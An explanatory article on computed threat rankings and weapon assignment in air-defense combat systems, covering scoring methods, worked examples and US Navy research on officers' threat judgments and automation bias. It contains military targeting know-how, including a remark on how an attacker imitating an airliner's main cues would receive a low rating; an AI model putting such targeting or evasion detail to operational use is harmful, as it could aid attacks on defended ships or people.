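# Ranked threat lists and prioritized weapon options in air defense and missile control

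## What is a ranked threat list, and what decision does it support?

A ranked threat list is an air-defense display on which a computer lists the aircraft and missiles near a ship or other defended site, with the most dangerous first. Some combat systems (the linked sensors, computers and weapons a crew fights with) can also rank weapons by how well they fit a given target. In both cases, a person reads the list and decides what to do. Such lists appeal to navies and armies because a crew may have only minutes to sort through dozens of aircraft. The worry is that people will accept the top item without checking it. Few researchers have tested this with military operators using weapon displays, so some of the evidence has to come from studies of students and of other kinds of work.

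### From a radar contact to a firing order

Sailors on a US Navy warship make these decisions in the combat information center, a dim room full of consoles where 10 to 20 of them stand watch at a time (Ziezulewicz, 2025, *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*). The tactical action officer leads them. The U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, lesson sheets for junior officers, describes this officer as the captain's representative in defending the ship, usually with authority to release weapons.

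When a radar detects an aircraft repeatedly, the combat system joins the detections into a track, which is a detected object, such as an aircraft or missile, that the system follows and displays. A tracking supervisor oversees the operators who keep the tracks accurate and those who try to identify them. To identify an aircraft, operators rely on a radio exchange called identification friend or foe, in which a ship's equipment sends a challenge and the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be hostile, neutral, or friendly with a broken transponder, according to the air-warfare sheet in the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*.

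The tactical action officer then makes the main judgment about which tracks are dangerous, with help from the rest of the watch. If the decision is to engage, the ship's weapons coordinator passes the orders to the gun or missile team.

Threat evaluation means judging how dangerous each track is to the defended ship or asset. Weapon assignment is the separate task of choosing which weapon to use against which target. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007), a review centered on ground-based air defense, divides threat into capability and intent. Capability is whether the aircraft could do harm, which depends on its weapons, how many others fly with it and how near it is. Intent is whether its crew means to do harm, which the defenders can only infer from clues such as heading, speed, altitude, the use of a fire-control radar or an attempt to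 avoid being tracked. According to the review, capability is rather straightforward to assess, but assessments of intent are often very subjective. That subjectivity is reason enough to treat any computed order of threats as an estimate.

In threat-by-threat assignment, the system gives the highest-ranked threat the best available weapon, then moves down the list. In multi-threat assignment, it considers all the threats together and looks for the best overall set of weapon-threat pairings. If the wrong track is ranked first, threat-by-threat assignment gives it the best available weapon.

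A list can rank tracks, to help the crew decide which to assess first, or weapons, to help them decide which to fire. *Real-Time Three-Dimensional Graphics Display for Antiair Warfare Command and Control* (1994), by Dennehy, Nesbitt and Sumey, describes a prototype for Navy air-defense commanders that supported both decisions. It ranked all tracks by the threat they posed to the force, to show commanders which to assess, and separately estimated how well individual ships and aircraft could intercept a particular threat. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment*, a design paper that follows Roux and van Vuuren's approach, links the two decisions more closely. Its system computes a threat value for each aircraft and uses those values to propose engagements. Of the cases in later sections, the priority list that Navy researchers proposed in 2002 ranks tracks, and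 the Tomahawk retargeting experiment ranked missiles.

### What the computed list replaces

Crews kept lists of contacts long before computers ranked them. The United States Fleet's *Radar Bulletin No. 6 (RADSIX) CIC Manual*, from the 1940s, gives the combat information center one status board keeper for air contacts and another for surface contacts. The U.S. Navy training sheets, written decades later, still include a written board listing each surface contact's bearing, range, course, speed and closest point of approach. They also mention automated status boards on ships with Aegis, the Navy's main air-defense combat system.

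Crews still wrote some information by hand after the boards were automated. Liebhaber and Feher reported in *Air Threat Assessment* (2002) that a typical center had over 20 consoles and up to eight different screen formats, yet its crew still noted critical data on a whiteboard or notepad. The air-defense team also kept a list of its "contacts of interest", the tracks it most wanted to watch, by hand, "either on a status board or on paper".

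With a computed list, the computer does the writing and rewriting, and it can recalculate the order whenever new data arrive. More importantly, it makes a first judgment of which contacts belong near the top. The crew still identifies contacts and decides whether to fire.

The list can also reduce how much data the crew has to look up. Dennehy and colleagues wrote that on the combat systems of the early 1990s, an officer who wanted a track's altitude had to select ("hook") the track with a trackball, press a button and read a block of text. To learn whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, the officer had to keep watching the altitude figure for changes. Crews did this repeatedly because altitude is so important in telling a threat from an airliner.

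### Five tracks, shown five ways

The tracks in this table are invented. A ship patrols off a coast, and its combat system displays five objects.

| Track | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | Speed (knots) | Direction | Identification reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7101 | 62 | 33,000 | 450 | Moving away | Civil |
| 7102 | 60 | 11,000 | 300 | Closing | None |
| 7103 | 21 | 400 | 120 | Closing | None |
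| 7104 | 45 | 24,000 | 420 | Moving away | Friendly military |
| 7105 | 42 | 3,000 | 420 | Closing | None |

A display that showed only this raw data would leave the officer to calculate arrival times. Track 7103 is the nearest, but at 120 knots it needs more than ten minutes to reach the ship. Track 7105 is twice as far away but needs only six minutes. Researchers have compared this format with others in which the same five tracks look quite different.

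| Display | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Raw data | All five tracks in number order, with the figures above |
| Filtered list | 7102, 7103, 7105 |
| Ranked list | 7105 High, 7103 Medium, 7102 Medium, 7101 Low, 7104 Low |
| Single recommendation | 7105 |
| Ranked list with confidence annotations | 7105 High (55% sure), 7103 Medium (80%), 7102 Medium (60%), 7101 Low (95%), 7104 Low (99%) |

A filtered list removes impossible options and shows the rest without ranking them. The rule here drops every track that is moving away or gives a friendly reply. A filter on weapons might drop every missile that cannot reach the target in time. Filtering can cause harm when the rule is wrong about a track, because that track disappears from the list, whereas a ranked list would still show it near the bottom.

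A ranked list orders or grades items by a computed priority, so that one is visibly first. A threat rating is the score or label that a person or an algorithm gives a track, such as High, Medium or Low. A single recommendation shows only one option, so an officer who doubts it has to go back to the raw data.

A confidence annotation is a number, word or graphic beside an item that shows the system's estimate of how likely that item is to be correct. Confidence is easy to confuse with threat. Track 7105 heads the list because it looks the most dangerous, but the system gives its High rating only a 55 percent chance of being right. An officer in a hurry could easily misread that figure as the chance that the aircraft is hostile.

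### How much of the choice the computer makes

Researchers often describe such differences with a scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. In the ten-level form that later authors usually cite, the computer gives no help at level 1, and at level 10 it acts on its own and ignores the human. At the levels that matter for lists, the computer offers a complete set of options (level 2), narrows them to a few (level 3), or suggests one (level 4).

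The single recommendation belongs at level 4, and the filtered list fits level 3 well enough. The ranked list is harder to place. The one in the table shows every track, as at level 2, but a version cut off after three tracks would look like level 3. Because one track is listed first, an officer can also read either version as a suggestion, which is level 4. Authors place ranked lists at different levels, so findings about "level 3" in two experiments may concern different kinds of display. Checking what was on the screen is safer than relying on the level number.

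A coarser division, between information automation and decision automation, avoids some of this trouble. Information automation gathers, filters or organizes data without recommending a choice, while decision automation ranks or recommends choices. Raw data and filtered lists fall under information automation, and the other three formats fall under decision automation. A ranking of tracks is a mild case of decision automation because it recommends only the order in which to look at them.

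### Time saved, and the price of a wrong order

Ranking helps because officers have little time to check many tracks. Dennehy and colleagues wrote that a Navy force may watch an area extending more than 300 nautical miles out, with over 100 aircraft in it at once, and may detect an antiship missile only a few seconds before impact. If hooking and reading one track took five seconds (an invented figure), one officer would need more than eight minutes to work through 100 tracks. Track 7105 arrives in six minutes, so the officer could reach it too late without a ranked list that puts it first.

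Newer equipment has not solved the problem. From October 2023, US destroyers in the Red Sea shot down drones and missiles that the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group, launched at shipping. A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that crews there "hook and look", meaning they select an unknown track, try to identify it, then verify and check again. The officer said this is hard with a couple of aircraft, harder with 15, and "very, very hard" with missiles and drones in the air as well. When a drone appears at nearly the same bearing and range as a friendly jet, the watch team or the radar sometimes swaps the two tracks. A ranked list would not protect against this, because a list computed after the swap would put the jet in the drone's position.

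Suppose track 7105 is a friendly fighter coming home with a dead transponder, and the slow track 7103 is a drone full of explosives. The officer now looks at the wrong track first because of the list, when there is little time to check. The officer may then show what psychologists call automation bias, which is following a computer's output without seeking contrary evidence, or despite having it. Firing on 7105 because it was first on the list would be a commission error, a wrong action taken because the automation advised it.

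Anchoring is starting from a given answer and adjusting it too little. For example, the officer might hear that friendly fighters are due back on that bearing and lower 7105 from High to Medium when the evidence supports Low. The officer looked for evidence and used it, but the list's initial rating still influenced the result. Liebhaber and Feher named anchoring among the errors that a threat display should help its users avoid.

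When a ranked list is in the right order, an officer who agrees with it decides correctly and quickly, so agreement is not in itself a bias. Rechecking every track would lose the time the ranking was meant to save. The list's value depends on how often its order is wrong, how often the officer notices, and how long noticing takes.

Crews also misjudge threats when they have no misleading ranking in front of them. On December 22, 2024, during a Houthi attack, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter about to land on its own carrier. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile passed within a plane length or two of another F/A-18. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Navy investigators found the ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for an antiship cruise missile. They also found that the equipment that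 should have identified the jets as friendly was not working, and the sailors on watch did not know it. The captain had a poor grasp of the situation, and the team in the combat information center could not help him improve it. The investigators concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong, given all the information the captain had.

That account mentions no ranked list, and it is hard to say whether one would have helped. A list that relied on the same failed identification equipment might well have put the two jets at the top, but one that also used information about where the carrier's aircraft were due to land might have put them near the bottom.

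## How does a computer put threats and weapons in order?

To make a ranked list, the computer gives each track a threat rating, often a number between 0 and 1, and sorts the tracks by it. The order depends almost entirely on how the computer calculates the rating. According to *Development and Demonstration of a Performance Evaluation Framework for Threat Evaluation* (Truter, 2016), many such systems are in service around the world, but their workings are mostly confidential. The methods described here therefore come from research designs and prototypes.

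Nobody knows the correct order, which is a problem for all of these methods. If an aircraft turns back before it attacks, there is no record of how dangerous it was. Designers therefore have to take their standard from another source, which differs from method to method.

### Rules and weighted cues

The simplest systems use if-then rules. Hammond (2017) reports in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* that combat systems commonly rely on algorithms drawn from military doctrine, many of which are if-then rules. In one example, the computer checks the track's identification reply. If the result is negative, it checks whether the platform is military and, if so, whether its fire-control radar is on. An answer counts as correct here if it matches the judgment of the people who wrote the doctrine.

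Some rules only flag aircraft. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* proposes flagging an aircraft when it enters forbidden airspace or when its speed differs too much from its earlier average. These rules require little knowledge of the enemy, but they can't rank the flagged aircraft because they treat them all the same.

To rank threats, a computer scores each cue (a piece of evidence such as speed or heading), multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results. Çöçelli and Arkın (2017), in *A Category Based Threat Evaluation Model Using Platform Kinematics Data*, built such a system for small naval vessels that have no equipment for identifying aircraft. It uses only position, speed and course. The speed score, for example, is the track's speed divided by the maximum for its category, air or surface. Çöçelli and Arkın took the cues and weights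 mostly from earlier studies of how officers judge threats, including the US Navy studies described in the next section, and then adjusted the weights after watching trials. The ranking therefore reflects the designers' judgment as well as the officers'.

Weights can also come from comparing criteria two at a time. Sahni and Das (2026), in *A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process*, compare six criteria in 15 pairs. In one pair, lethality counts five times as much as range. The weights are still based on opinion, though the method turns those opinions into numbers in an orderly way.

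### Time and distance

Geometry gives a less subjective measure. The closest point of approach is the point at which a track will pass nearest the ship if neither changes course or speed. Let **r** be the track's position relative to the ship and **v** its velocity relative to the ship. The time to the closest point, t, and the distance between track and ship at that moment, d, are

t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

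d = |**r** + t**v**|

where the dot is the scalar product of the two vectors and the bars mean length. A negative t means that the closest point is already in the past.

Hammond adds d / |**v**|, the time the track would need to fly straight to the ship after turning sharply at the closest point, and the total is the "time before hit". In the invented example from the previous section, track 7105 is 42 nautical miles and six minutes from the ship. If the ship is stationary and the track's course is 10 degrees off a direct line to it, the track will pass 7.3 miles away after 5.9 minutes, and its time before hit is about 7 minutes. A list sorted by time would still put 7105 ahead of 7103, which is nearer but slower.

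Comparing a predicted arrival time with the actual one tests the prediction, but not the assumption that the earliest arrival is the most dangerous, since an airliner on the same course and speed as 7105 would get the same time. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* also suggests a pessimistic version of the measure, which assumes the aircraft turns toward the defended asset as tightly as it can and then flies there as fast as possible.

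When a battery defends several assets, the paper's method rates every pairing of aircraft and asset, multiplies each rating by the asset's priority, and adds up the results for each aircraft. Suppose a radar has priority 0.7 and a bridge 0.3. Aircraft X rates 0.4 against the radar and 0.9 against the bridge, for a total of 0.55. Aircraft Y rates 0.7 against the radar and 0.1 against the bridge, for a total of 0.52. X ranks above Y, even though Y is the greater danger to the radar, the more important asset.

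### Probabilities

A Bayesian network is a set of linked variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the variables linked to it. Hammond works through one with three variables: whether a track is capable of doing harm, whether it has hostile intent, and whether it is a threat. The probability of capability is 0.9. Hostile intent has a probability of 0.7 if the track is capable and 0.2 if it isn't. A track with both is certain to be a threat, one with capability alone has a 0.1 chance, one with hostile intent alone has a 0.2 chance, and one with neither has no chance. Adding up the cases gives

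(0.9 × 0.7 × 1) + (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2) + 0 = 0.661

so the track's rating is 66.1 percent.

The most elaborate model in *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* estimates the probability that an aircraft will destroy an asset. Roughly, it multiplies together the chances that the aircraft attacks, that its weapon hits, and that a hit destroys the asset. It does this for each combination of aircraft, weapon and attack technique the enemy might use.

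Unlike a weighted score, a probability could be checked against events. About two thirds of all tracks rated at 66 percent should turn out to be threats. In practice, the inputs come largely from expert opinion, intelligence reports and weapon manufacturers' hit rates. According to the paper, the model depends on detailed knowledge of enemy weapons and doctrine, which is hard to get.

### Trained neural networks

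A neural network learns to score from examples, so nobody has to write the scoring formula. Its designers pair each example with the right answer, called a label, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs match the labels. The labels therefore determine what counts as a correct ranking.

Taşdemir and Atan (2026), in *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*, collected 223 targets from the results tables of 56 earlier studies. They described each target by 26 criteria, including distance, speed, altitude and jamming capability. That makes 5,798 inputs, but the earlier studies supplied only 1,552. They estimated the other 4,246, nearly three quarters, from similar targets.

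Each label is the square root of the product of the threat score published in the earlier study and a weighted sum of the target's criteria. The weights are proportional to how often the 56 studies used each criterion, which is a questionable measure of how much it indicates danger. Distance, which 49 studies used, gets 0.133. Whether the target has launched a missile gets 0.008, slightly less than the weather, because only three studies included it.

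The best network had ten units in its hidden layer. On the 20% of targets held back for testing, its outputs had a correlation of 0.96 with the labels and a mean squared error of 0.0025, or a typical error of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is less impressive than it sounds because the labels are partly a formula applied to the same inputs, so the network was to some extent relearning that formula. None of the labels records whether a real aircraft attacked. Taşdemir and Atan also filled in missing inputs using targets with similar threat scores, which may have leaked information about the labels.

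Thirty-eight experts also ranked 20 types of target, and their rankings differed widely. A network could learn from the average ranking, but the average wouldn't show which expert was right.

Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, avoids expert labels. *Eval-PPO* (2025) describes threat scorers trained this way in a game where a tower faces monsters, and the game sets the standard of success. The networks trained against at most three monsters and generally beat a rule-based scorer when facing four to six. However, their results fell from between 0.58 and 0.73 with four monsters to between 0.10 and 0.23 with six. A scorer that degrades this fast would be least reliable when there are many attackers, which is when a crew most needs a list.

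For air defense, a more useful way to compare threat-scoring methods might be by whether the defended assets survive. Johansson and Falkman (2008) proposed this in *A survivability-based testbed for comparing threat evaluation algorithms*. But survival also depends on which weapons the defenders fire at which threats.

### From a threat list to a firing plan

Military researchers usually treat weapon assignment as a problem of minimizing the damage that remains after all the weapons have fired. Truter describes the goal as making the threats' total chance of survival, weighted by threat value, as small as possible. In symbols, the aim is to minimize

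D = Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)

Here D is the total expected damage, i stands for a threat and j for a weapon. Vᵢ, the value of threat i, is the damage expected if it gets through. The probability that weapon j destroys threat i is pᵢⱼ, so 1 − pᵢⱼ is the probability that the threat survives that weapon. Π means to multiply these survival probabilities for all the weapons assigned to threat i, and Σ means to add the results for all threats. Each weapon can go to only one threat, and a threat with no weapon assigned keeps its full value. The formula assumes that one weapon's success or failure doesn't affect another's.

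Suppose there are two threats, A with a value of 10 and B with a value of 9. Weapon 1 destroys A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.8. Weapon 2 destroys A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. There are four ways to assign both weapons to threats.

| Assignment | Expected damage from A | Expected damage from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon 1 on A, weapon 2 on B | 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 | 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 | 8.2 |
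| Weapon 2 on A, weapon 1 on B | 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 | 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Both on A | 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Both on B | 10.0 | 9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.44 | 11.44 |

Threat-by-threat assignment gives the best weapon, weapon 1, to the top threat, A, which leaves expected damage of 8.2. Giving A the slightly worse weapon cuts that to 3.8, because only weapon 1 works well against B. The correct threat ranking therefore leads to more expected damage than a ranking that wrongly puts B first.

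Ranking the weapons for each target doesn't solve this either, because Weapon 1 is first on the lists for A and B, and it can't go to both.

The best plan also depends on how much the threats differ in value. If B's value were 1 instead of 9, A would still be first and B second, but putting weapon 1 on A would now leave 1.8 and putting it on B would leave 2.2. An officer who saw only the order could not tell whether B's value was 9 or 1.

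With ten threats and ten weapons there are ten billion ways to assign every weapon, so large problems need shortcuts. Truter used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines good plans to find better ones. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) had a large language model assign interceptors to targets in a simulation, using information such as threat direction, closing speed and the priority of the defended assets.

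### What the order hides

Ranking targets hides how far apart their scores are. Sahni and Das scored nine types of target. A tactical ballistic missile came first with 0.617, while second to fifth place all fell between 0.406 and 0.397. On a numbered list, the step from first to second would look the same as the step from second to third.

Those scores also show how much an error made before the sorting starts can change the list. Sahni and Das rank targets with a method called TOPSIS, which normally compares each target with an ideal made from the best value that any target has on each criterion. Their printed calculation instead compares each target with the highest and lowest of its own values. Applying the standard calculation to the same figures and weights moves the ballistic missile from first place to last and puts a group of bombers first, but an officer could not detect the error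 from the finished list.

Threat scores can differ by less than the system's own error. In Taşdemir and Atan's demonstration with five targets, a bomber ranked first with 0.730, and the next three targets scored 0.638, 0.632 and 0.628. The network's typical error is about five times the spread among those three scores, so their order means very little.

The scores also don't show which inputs were missing. For all five targets, 11 of the 26 criteria were blank, including intent, missile launch and distance, the most heavily weighted criterion. The system filled them in and printed scores to four decimal places. Taşdemir and Atan included a criterion that raises a target's rating when little is known about it, so that crews don't overlook obscure targets. This seems a sensible precaution, but it means a high rating can reflect either evidence of danger or a lack of evidence.

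Hammond criticizes Bayesian networks on similar grounds, because they can't distinguish equal probabilities from total ignorance. Hammond's alternative, an evidential network, can leave part of the belief unassigned. If an active fire-control radar means a 70 to 90 percent chance that a weapon launch follows, the network puts 0.7 on launch, 0.1 on no launch and 0.2 on "don't know". But sorting tracks requires a single number for each. The usual conversion splits the unassigned 0.2 equally between launch and no launch, which gives 0.8 for launch. A track with firm evidence of 0.8 for launch and 0.2 against gets the same number. A later section discusses whether it helps to show the uncertainty beside the rating.

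The choice of weights can also decide the order. Suppose a system rates every track that is moving away zero and scores the others on speed and distance. The speed score is speed divided by 600 knots, and the distance score is 1 minus range divided by 70 miles. Track 7105 scores 0.7 for speed and 0.4 for distance, while track 7103 scores 0.2 and 0.7.

| Weight on speed | Weight on distance | Rating of 7105 | Rating of 7103 | Listed first |
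|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.520 | 0.500 | 7105 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.505 | 0.525 | 7103 |

Changing the weights by 0.05 swaps the top two tracks, even though neither aircraft has changed its behavior. Few experts could say with confidence that the weight for speed should be 0.40 rather than 0.35. A designer can at least test how sensitive the ranking is by varying the weights slightly and counting how often the top track changes.

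### Lists that keep reordering

Even with fixed weights, the order can change from one moment to the next. With the weights in the table's top row, 7105 loses its lead if its measured speed falls by more than 30 knots. Turns have a larger effect on any rating that uses the closest point of approach, because the calculation assumes a constant course. In the earlier example, a 10-degree turn by 7105 moves its predicted closest point from directly over the ship to more than 7 miles away. If the aircraft weaves, its rating may rise and fall with every turn. A typical medium-range radar updates every two to four seconds, according to *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment*, so the list could change 15 to 30 times a minute. The paper warns that the amount of data and how fast it changes can easily overwhelm an operator.

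A list that keeps reordering is hard to use. An officer who looks down to read a track's altitude may look back to find a different track in that row, or may select the wrong one if two rows swap just before the button press. The officer also can't tell from the movement alone whether an aircraft has begun an attack or a radar measurement has fluctuated. If most of the changes are noise, officers will probably learn to ignore all of them, including the ones that matter. Reordering is worse when the system assigns weapons from the list, because each swap can redirect a weapon. One of Autenrieb and Ostermann's aims was to reduce this switching.

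Designers can steady the list by averaging the ratings over several updates, or by swapping two tracks only when the lower track's rating exceeds the other's by a set margin. Both methods delay changes in the order. With a margin of 0.05, the list would keep 7105 on top even after 7103 had overtaken it by 0.02. This is harmless if the difference is noise, but dangerous if 7103 has really become the greater threat. A missile that appears suddenly at close range has to go straight to the top, so the system also needs a rule for when to ignore the margin.

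## What did US Navy studies say a threat list should show?

The US Navy's research on threat lists followed two disasters in the Persian Gulf. In 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark failed to recognize an approaching Iraqi aircraft as a threat before it hit the ship with missiles. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. A congressional investigation of the airliner shootdown suggested that stress may have played a part. The Navy then set up a program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) to study how crews decide under pressure and which displays might help them.

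### The TADMUS display and its priority list

The researchers first looked at how officers already worked. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that captains and tactical action officers mostly assessed a situation by matching it to something they had seen before, and much less often by constructing a story to explain what they saw. In simulator tests with existing equipment, even experienced officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, or attributed one track's actions to another. Some kept their first judgment of a track for the whole scenario, regardless of what they learned later.

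The team therefore built a prototype that kept each track's history and the crew's planned responses on the screen. To leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers, they tried not to filter or heavily process the data. The track priority list was an exception, since a computer had to rank the tracks by importance.

Rummel (1995), in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, showed an early version of the list to seven commanding officers and nine tactical action officers, who averaged 18 years of service. Each line gave a track's number, up to three guesses at its intent (such as attack, harassment or reconnaissance), its status, the next action to take and the time left to take it. The top line of the sample list marked a track as immediate, gave "Engage" as the next action and allowed 30 seconds. Such a list automates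 much more of the decision than one that only ranks tracks. One officer wanted the word "engage" to flash. Rummel advised against it because several officers had said that inexperienced colleagues tend to engage too early.

Aegis ships already had a priority list, which ordered tracks largely by the ship's last opportunity to engage them. That order makes sense if everything approaching is hostile. In the ambiguous situations that TADMUS was meant for, one officer considered it useless and never used the list.

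The officers didn't agree on a better rule. Two wanted to combine identification (hostile first, then assumed enemy, unevaluated and assumed friendly) with the time until the track could fire and the last opportunity to engage it. Another thought automatic ranking was unrealistic because the crew usually doesn't know what weapons an aircraft carries or their range, and he or she preferred to pick the tracks by hand. A fourth thought the rule hardly mattered as long as the list had room for every important track.

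Rummel recommended that the top tracks be within one or two places of their proper rank. A list could meet that standard with the wrong track on top. This would do little harm if an officer read the first few lines, but it could be disastrous if the officer acted on the first line alone.

Eleven of the officers also described how they would use the whole display. Five would look at the evidence about a track before turning to priorities and responses. Three would start with the computer's priorities or suggested responses and then check them. The other three would hardly use the system. One officer planned to skip the top line, presumably having already dealt with that track, and look further down for "who to worry about next". Another would start by checking whether the list had the threat on the top line. One warned that people tend to rely too much on machines.

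These are predictions by people who had never used the system under pressure. The answers to Rummel's questions about another window, which listed the evidence for each guess at a track's intent, are a reason to be cautious about those predictions. Nine of 11 officers preferred the full list of evidence to a filtered one. They thought it very desirable to be able to verify the computer's suggestions, but not necessary to do so, so an officer could insist on a display that allows checking and still seldom check.

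### What the simulator experiment found

Morrison and colleagues tested a working prototype with eight expert teams, each centered on a commanding officer and a tactical action officer. Each team went through four simulated peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous tracks. They had the prototype beside their usual displays in two missions and worked without it in the other two. At set times, the researchers asked the teams which tracks were of greatest interest and compared their answers with those of five independent experts.

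Teams using the prototype named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through the scenarios. The difference disappeared late in the scenarios, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious by then. Teams with the prototype were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They did not issue more warnings or point their fire-control radar at more tracks, both of which can provoke the other side. They talked less, mainly because they didn't need to ask each other for sensor data as often.

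This is good evidence for the system as a whole, though from only eight teams, but weak evidence for the priority list, because the researchers lacked the resources to test each part of the display separately. Observers noted once a minute where the officers were looking and found that the officers used three other parts most: the summary of the selected track, its altitude profile and the planned responses. The comparison also can't show whether officers would have noticed a list in the wrong order.

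Afterward, the officers asked for more tracks on the list and the ability to override the computer's priorities. The next version had a row of buttons along the bottom of the screen, with the highest-priority track on the left. The buttons moved as priorities changed, which the designers saw as an advantage because it could draw an officer's attention away from a single track. The movement also makes it easier to select the wrong track, as with any list that keeps reordering.

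Morrison and colleagues call the method that ordered these buttons "fairly simple". Liebhaber and Feher report that experienced Navy personnel thought the system's method of rating and ranking threats was too simple. Liebhaber and Feher do not list its faults, but the officers in Rummel's study had wanted a ranking to consider factors beyond time and distance, such as identification, flight profile, region and the political situation. The Navy researchers responded with a new series of studies on how officers rate threats.

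### Eighteen cues, of which six dominate

Liebhaber carried out these studies with Smith, Kobus and others between 1999 and 2001. The participants were US Navy personnel who had served at sea in air-defense roles on Aegis ships for an average of three and a half years. The researchers used interviews, task analysis and experiments to find out which cues the participants looked at, in what order, and how each cue changed their threat ratings.

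They identified 18 cues, although a participant typically used only 6 to 13 of them on any one aircraft. Each cue's weight reflected how often and how early participants used it. These six had the greatest weight:

| Order | Cue | What the officer learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Origin | The country the aircraft most likely came from |
| 2 | Identification reply | Whether its signals mark it as friendly or perhaps neutral |
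| 3 | Intelligence report | What intelligence sources have reported |
| 4 | Altitude | Its height, or whether it is climbing or descending |
| 5 | Airlane | How close it is to a known commercial route |
| 6 | Radar signature | What type of radar it is using |

The other twelve were speed, course, range, closest point of approach, recent maneuvers, number of aircraft, coordination with other tracks, visible weapons, position relative to its estimated weapon range, whether it was over land or water, visibility, and nearby friendly support. A list based on time and distance depends almost entirely on speed, range and closest point of approach, which are all in this lower group. That may explain why experienced officers found such lists crude.

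However, the weights reflect officers' habits. An officer might check origin first because it is quick to find, even if another cue better separates friend from enemy. An enemy can also manipulate some of the favored cues. Officers in Rummel's study pointed out that some identification replies are easy to fake, that an attacker can fly a harmless-looking profile, and that a hostile pilot would switch off anything that emits a signal.

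### Explaining away the evidence

Participants first decided what kind of aircraft each one probably was, such as an airliner or a tactical military aircraft, and this determined which cues they checked and what values they expected. Liebhaber and Feher call such a set of expectations a template, which also includes a baseline threat rating for that type of aircraft. The better an aircraft matched its template, the lower the threat rating participants gave it.

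When a cue didn't match their template, participants fitted it into that template, and the researchers found no evidence that they switched to another. In about 36 percent of such cases, participants explained the mismatch by blaming something else for the odd reading or suggesting a plausible purpose for the aircraft's behavior. For example, an officer who has decided that a track is an airliner might attribute an unexpected descent to bad weather.

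Participants could still change the threat rating without changing the template. They were likely to do so when even one of the six main cues conflicted with their expectations, but the overall pattern of evidence had less influence. Several small oddities might therefore worry an officer less than one unusual altitude, even if together they were stronger evidence of an attack. In the TADMUS simulator tests, some officers kept their first judgment throughout. Together, these results suggest that an early mistake about an aircraft's type can be hard to undo.

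### How the algorithm rates a track

Liebhaber and Feher turned these findings into a model of the officers' reasoning, and built a rule-based algorithm from it. The model rates threat from 1 (low) to 7 (high) and works as follows:

1. Start with a template for the type of aircraft, including its expected values and baseline rating. The studies did not investigate how officers choose the template.
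2. Read the six main cues.
3. Compare each value with the expected range. If it falls outside, reduce the template's "fit" by the weight of that cue.
4. Move the threat rating up or down by an amount that depends on the value. For an aircraft near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8.
5. Stop if all six cues match. Otherwise, read the template's other cues, raising the fit for each match and reducing it for each mismatch, until the fit returns to 100 percent or the cues run out.

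The size of each adjustment came from experienced participants, who told the researchers how much threat they saw in particular changes.

Suppose the model treats a track as an airliner, with a baseline of 2.0 and an expected altitude of 20,000 feet or higher. Only the speed adjustment in this example comes from the study.

| Cue | Match? | Fit afterward | Adjustment | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
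| Five of the six main cues | Yes | 100% | 0 | 2.0 |
| Altitude, 10,000 feet | No | 90% | +1.0 | 3.0 |
| Speed, 250 knots | Yes | 96% | +0.2 | 3.2 |
| Course, along the airlane | Yes | 100% | 0 | 3.2 |

The model stops here, with ten of the 18 cues unused. Two unremarkable cues have offset the odd altitude, and any alarming cue later in the order cannot affect the rating. If the altitude had matched too, the model would have stopped before using the speed, and the rating would have been 2.0 at either 250 or 500 knots. An attacker who could imitate an airliner on the six main cues would get an airliner's rating.

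Liebhaber and Feher doubted that participants simply added up evidence, because those who looked at more cues did not give higher ratings. But a sum need not grow with the number of cues, since some evidence lowers a rating. Their own model adds adjustments to a baseline and has a rule for when to stop.

### Agreement with 17 experts

The researchers tested the algorithm on data from one of their earlier experiments and compared its ratings with those of the 17 experienced participants. The correlation was 0.708 (p = .022), and the algorithm's ratings fell within the range of disagreement among the experts. Both the algorithm and the experts rated enemy tracks higher than friendly ones.

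A correlation of 0.708 means that the two sets of ratings tended to rise and fall together and shared about half of their variation. Liebhaber and Feher do not say how many tracks they compared, but a standard two-sided test would give their p-value with about ten tracks. With so few, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.14 to 0.93, so the true correlation could be anything from slight to almost perfect.

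A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the right track is at the top of the list. If experts rate five tracks 7, 6, 3, 2 and 1, and an algorithm rates them 6, 7, 3, 2 and 1, the correlation is 0.96 but the first two tracks are in the wrong order. The correlation also wouldn't change if the algorithm rated every track a point too high, although some tracks might then move from Medium to High.

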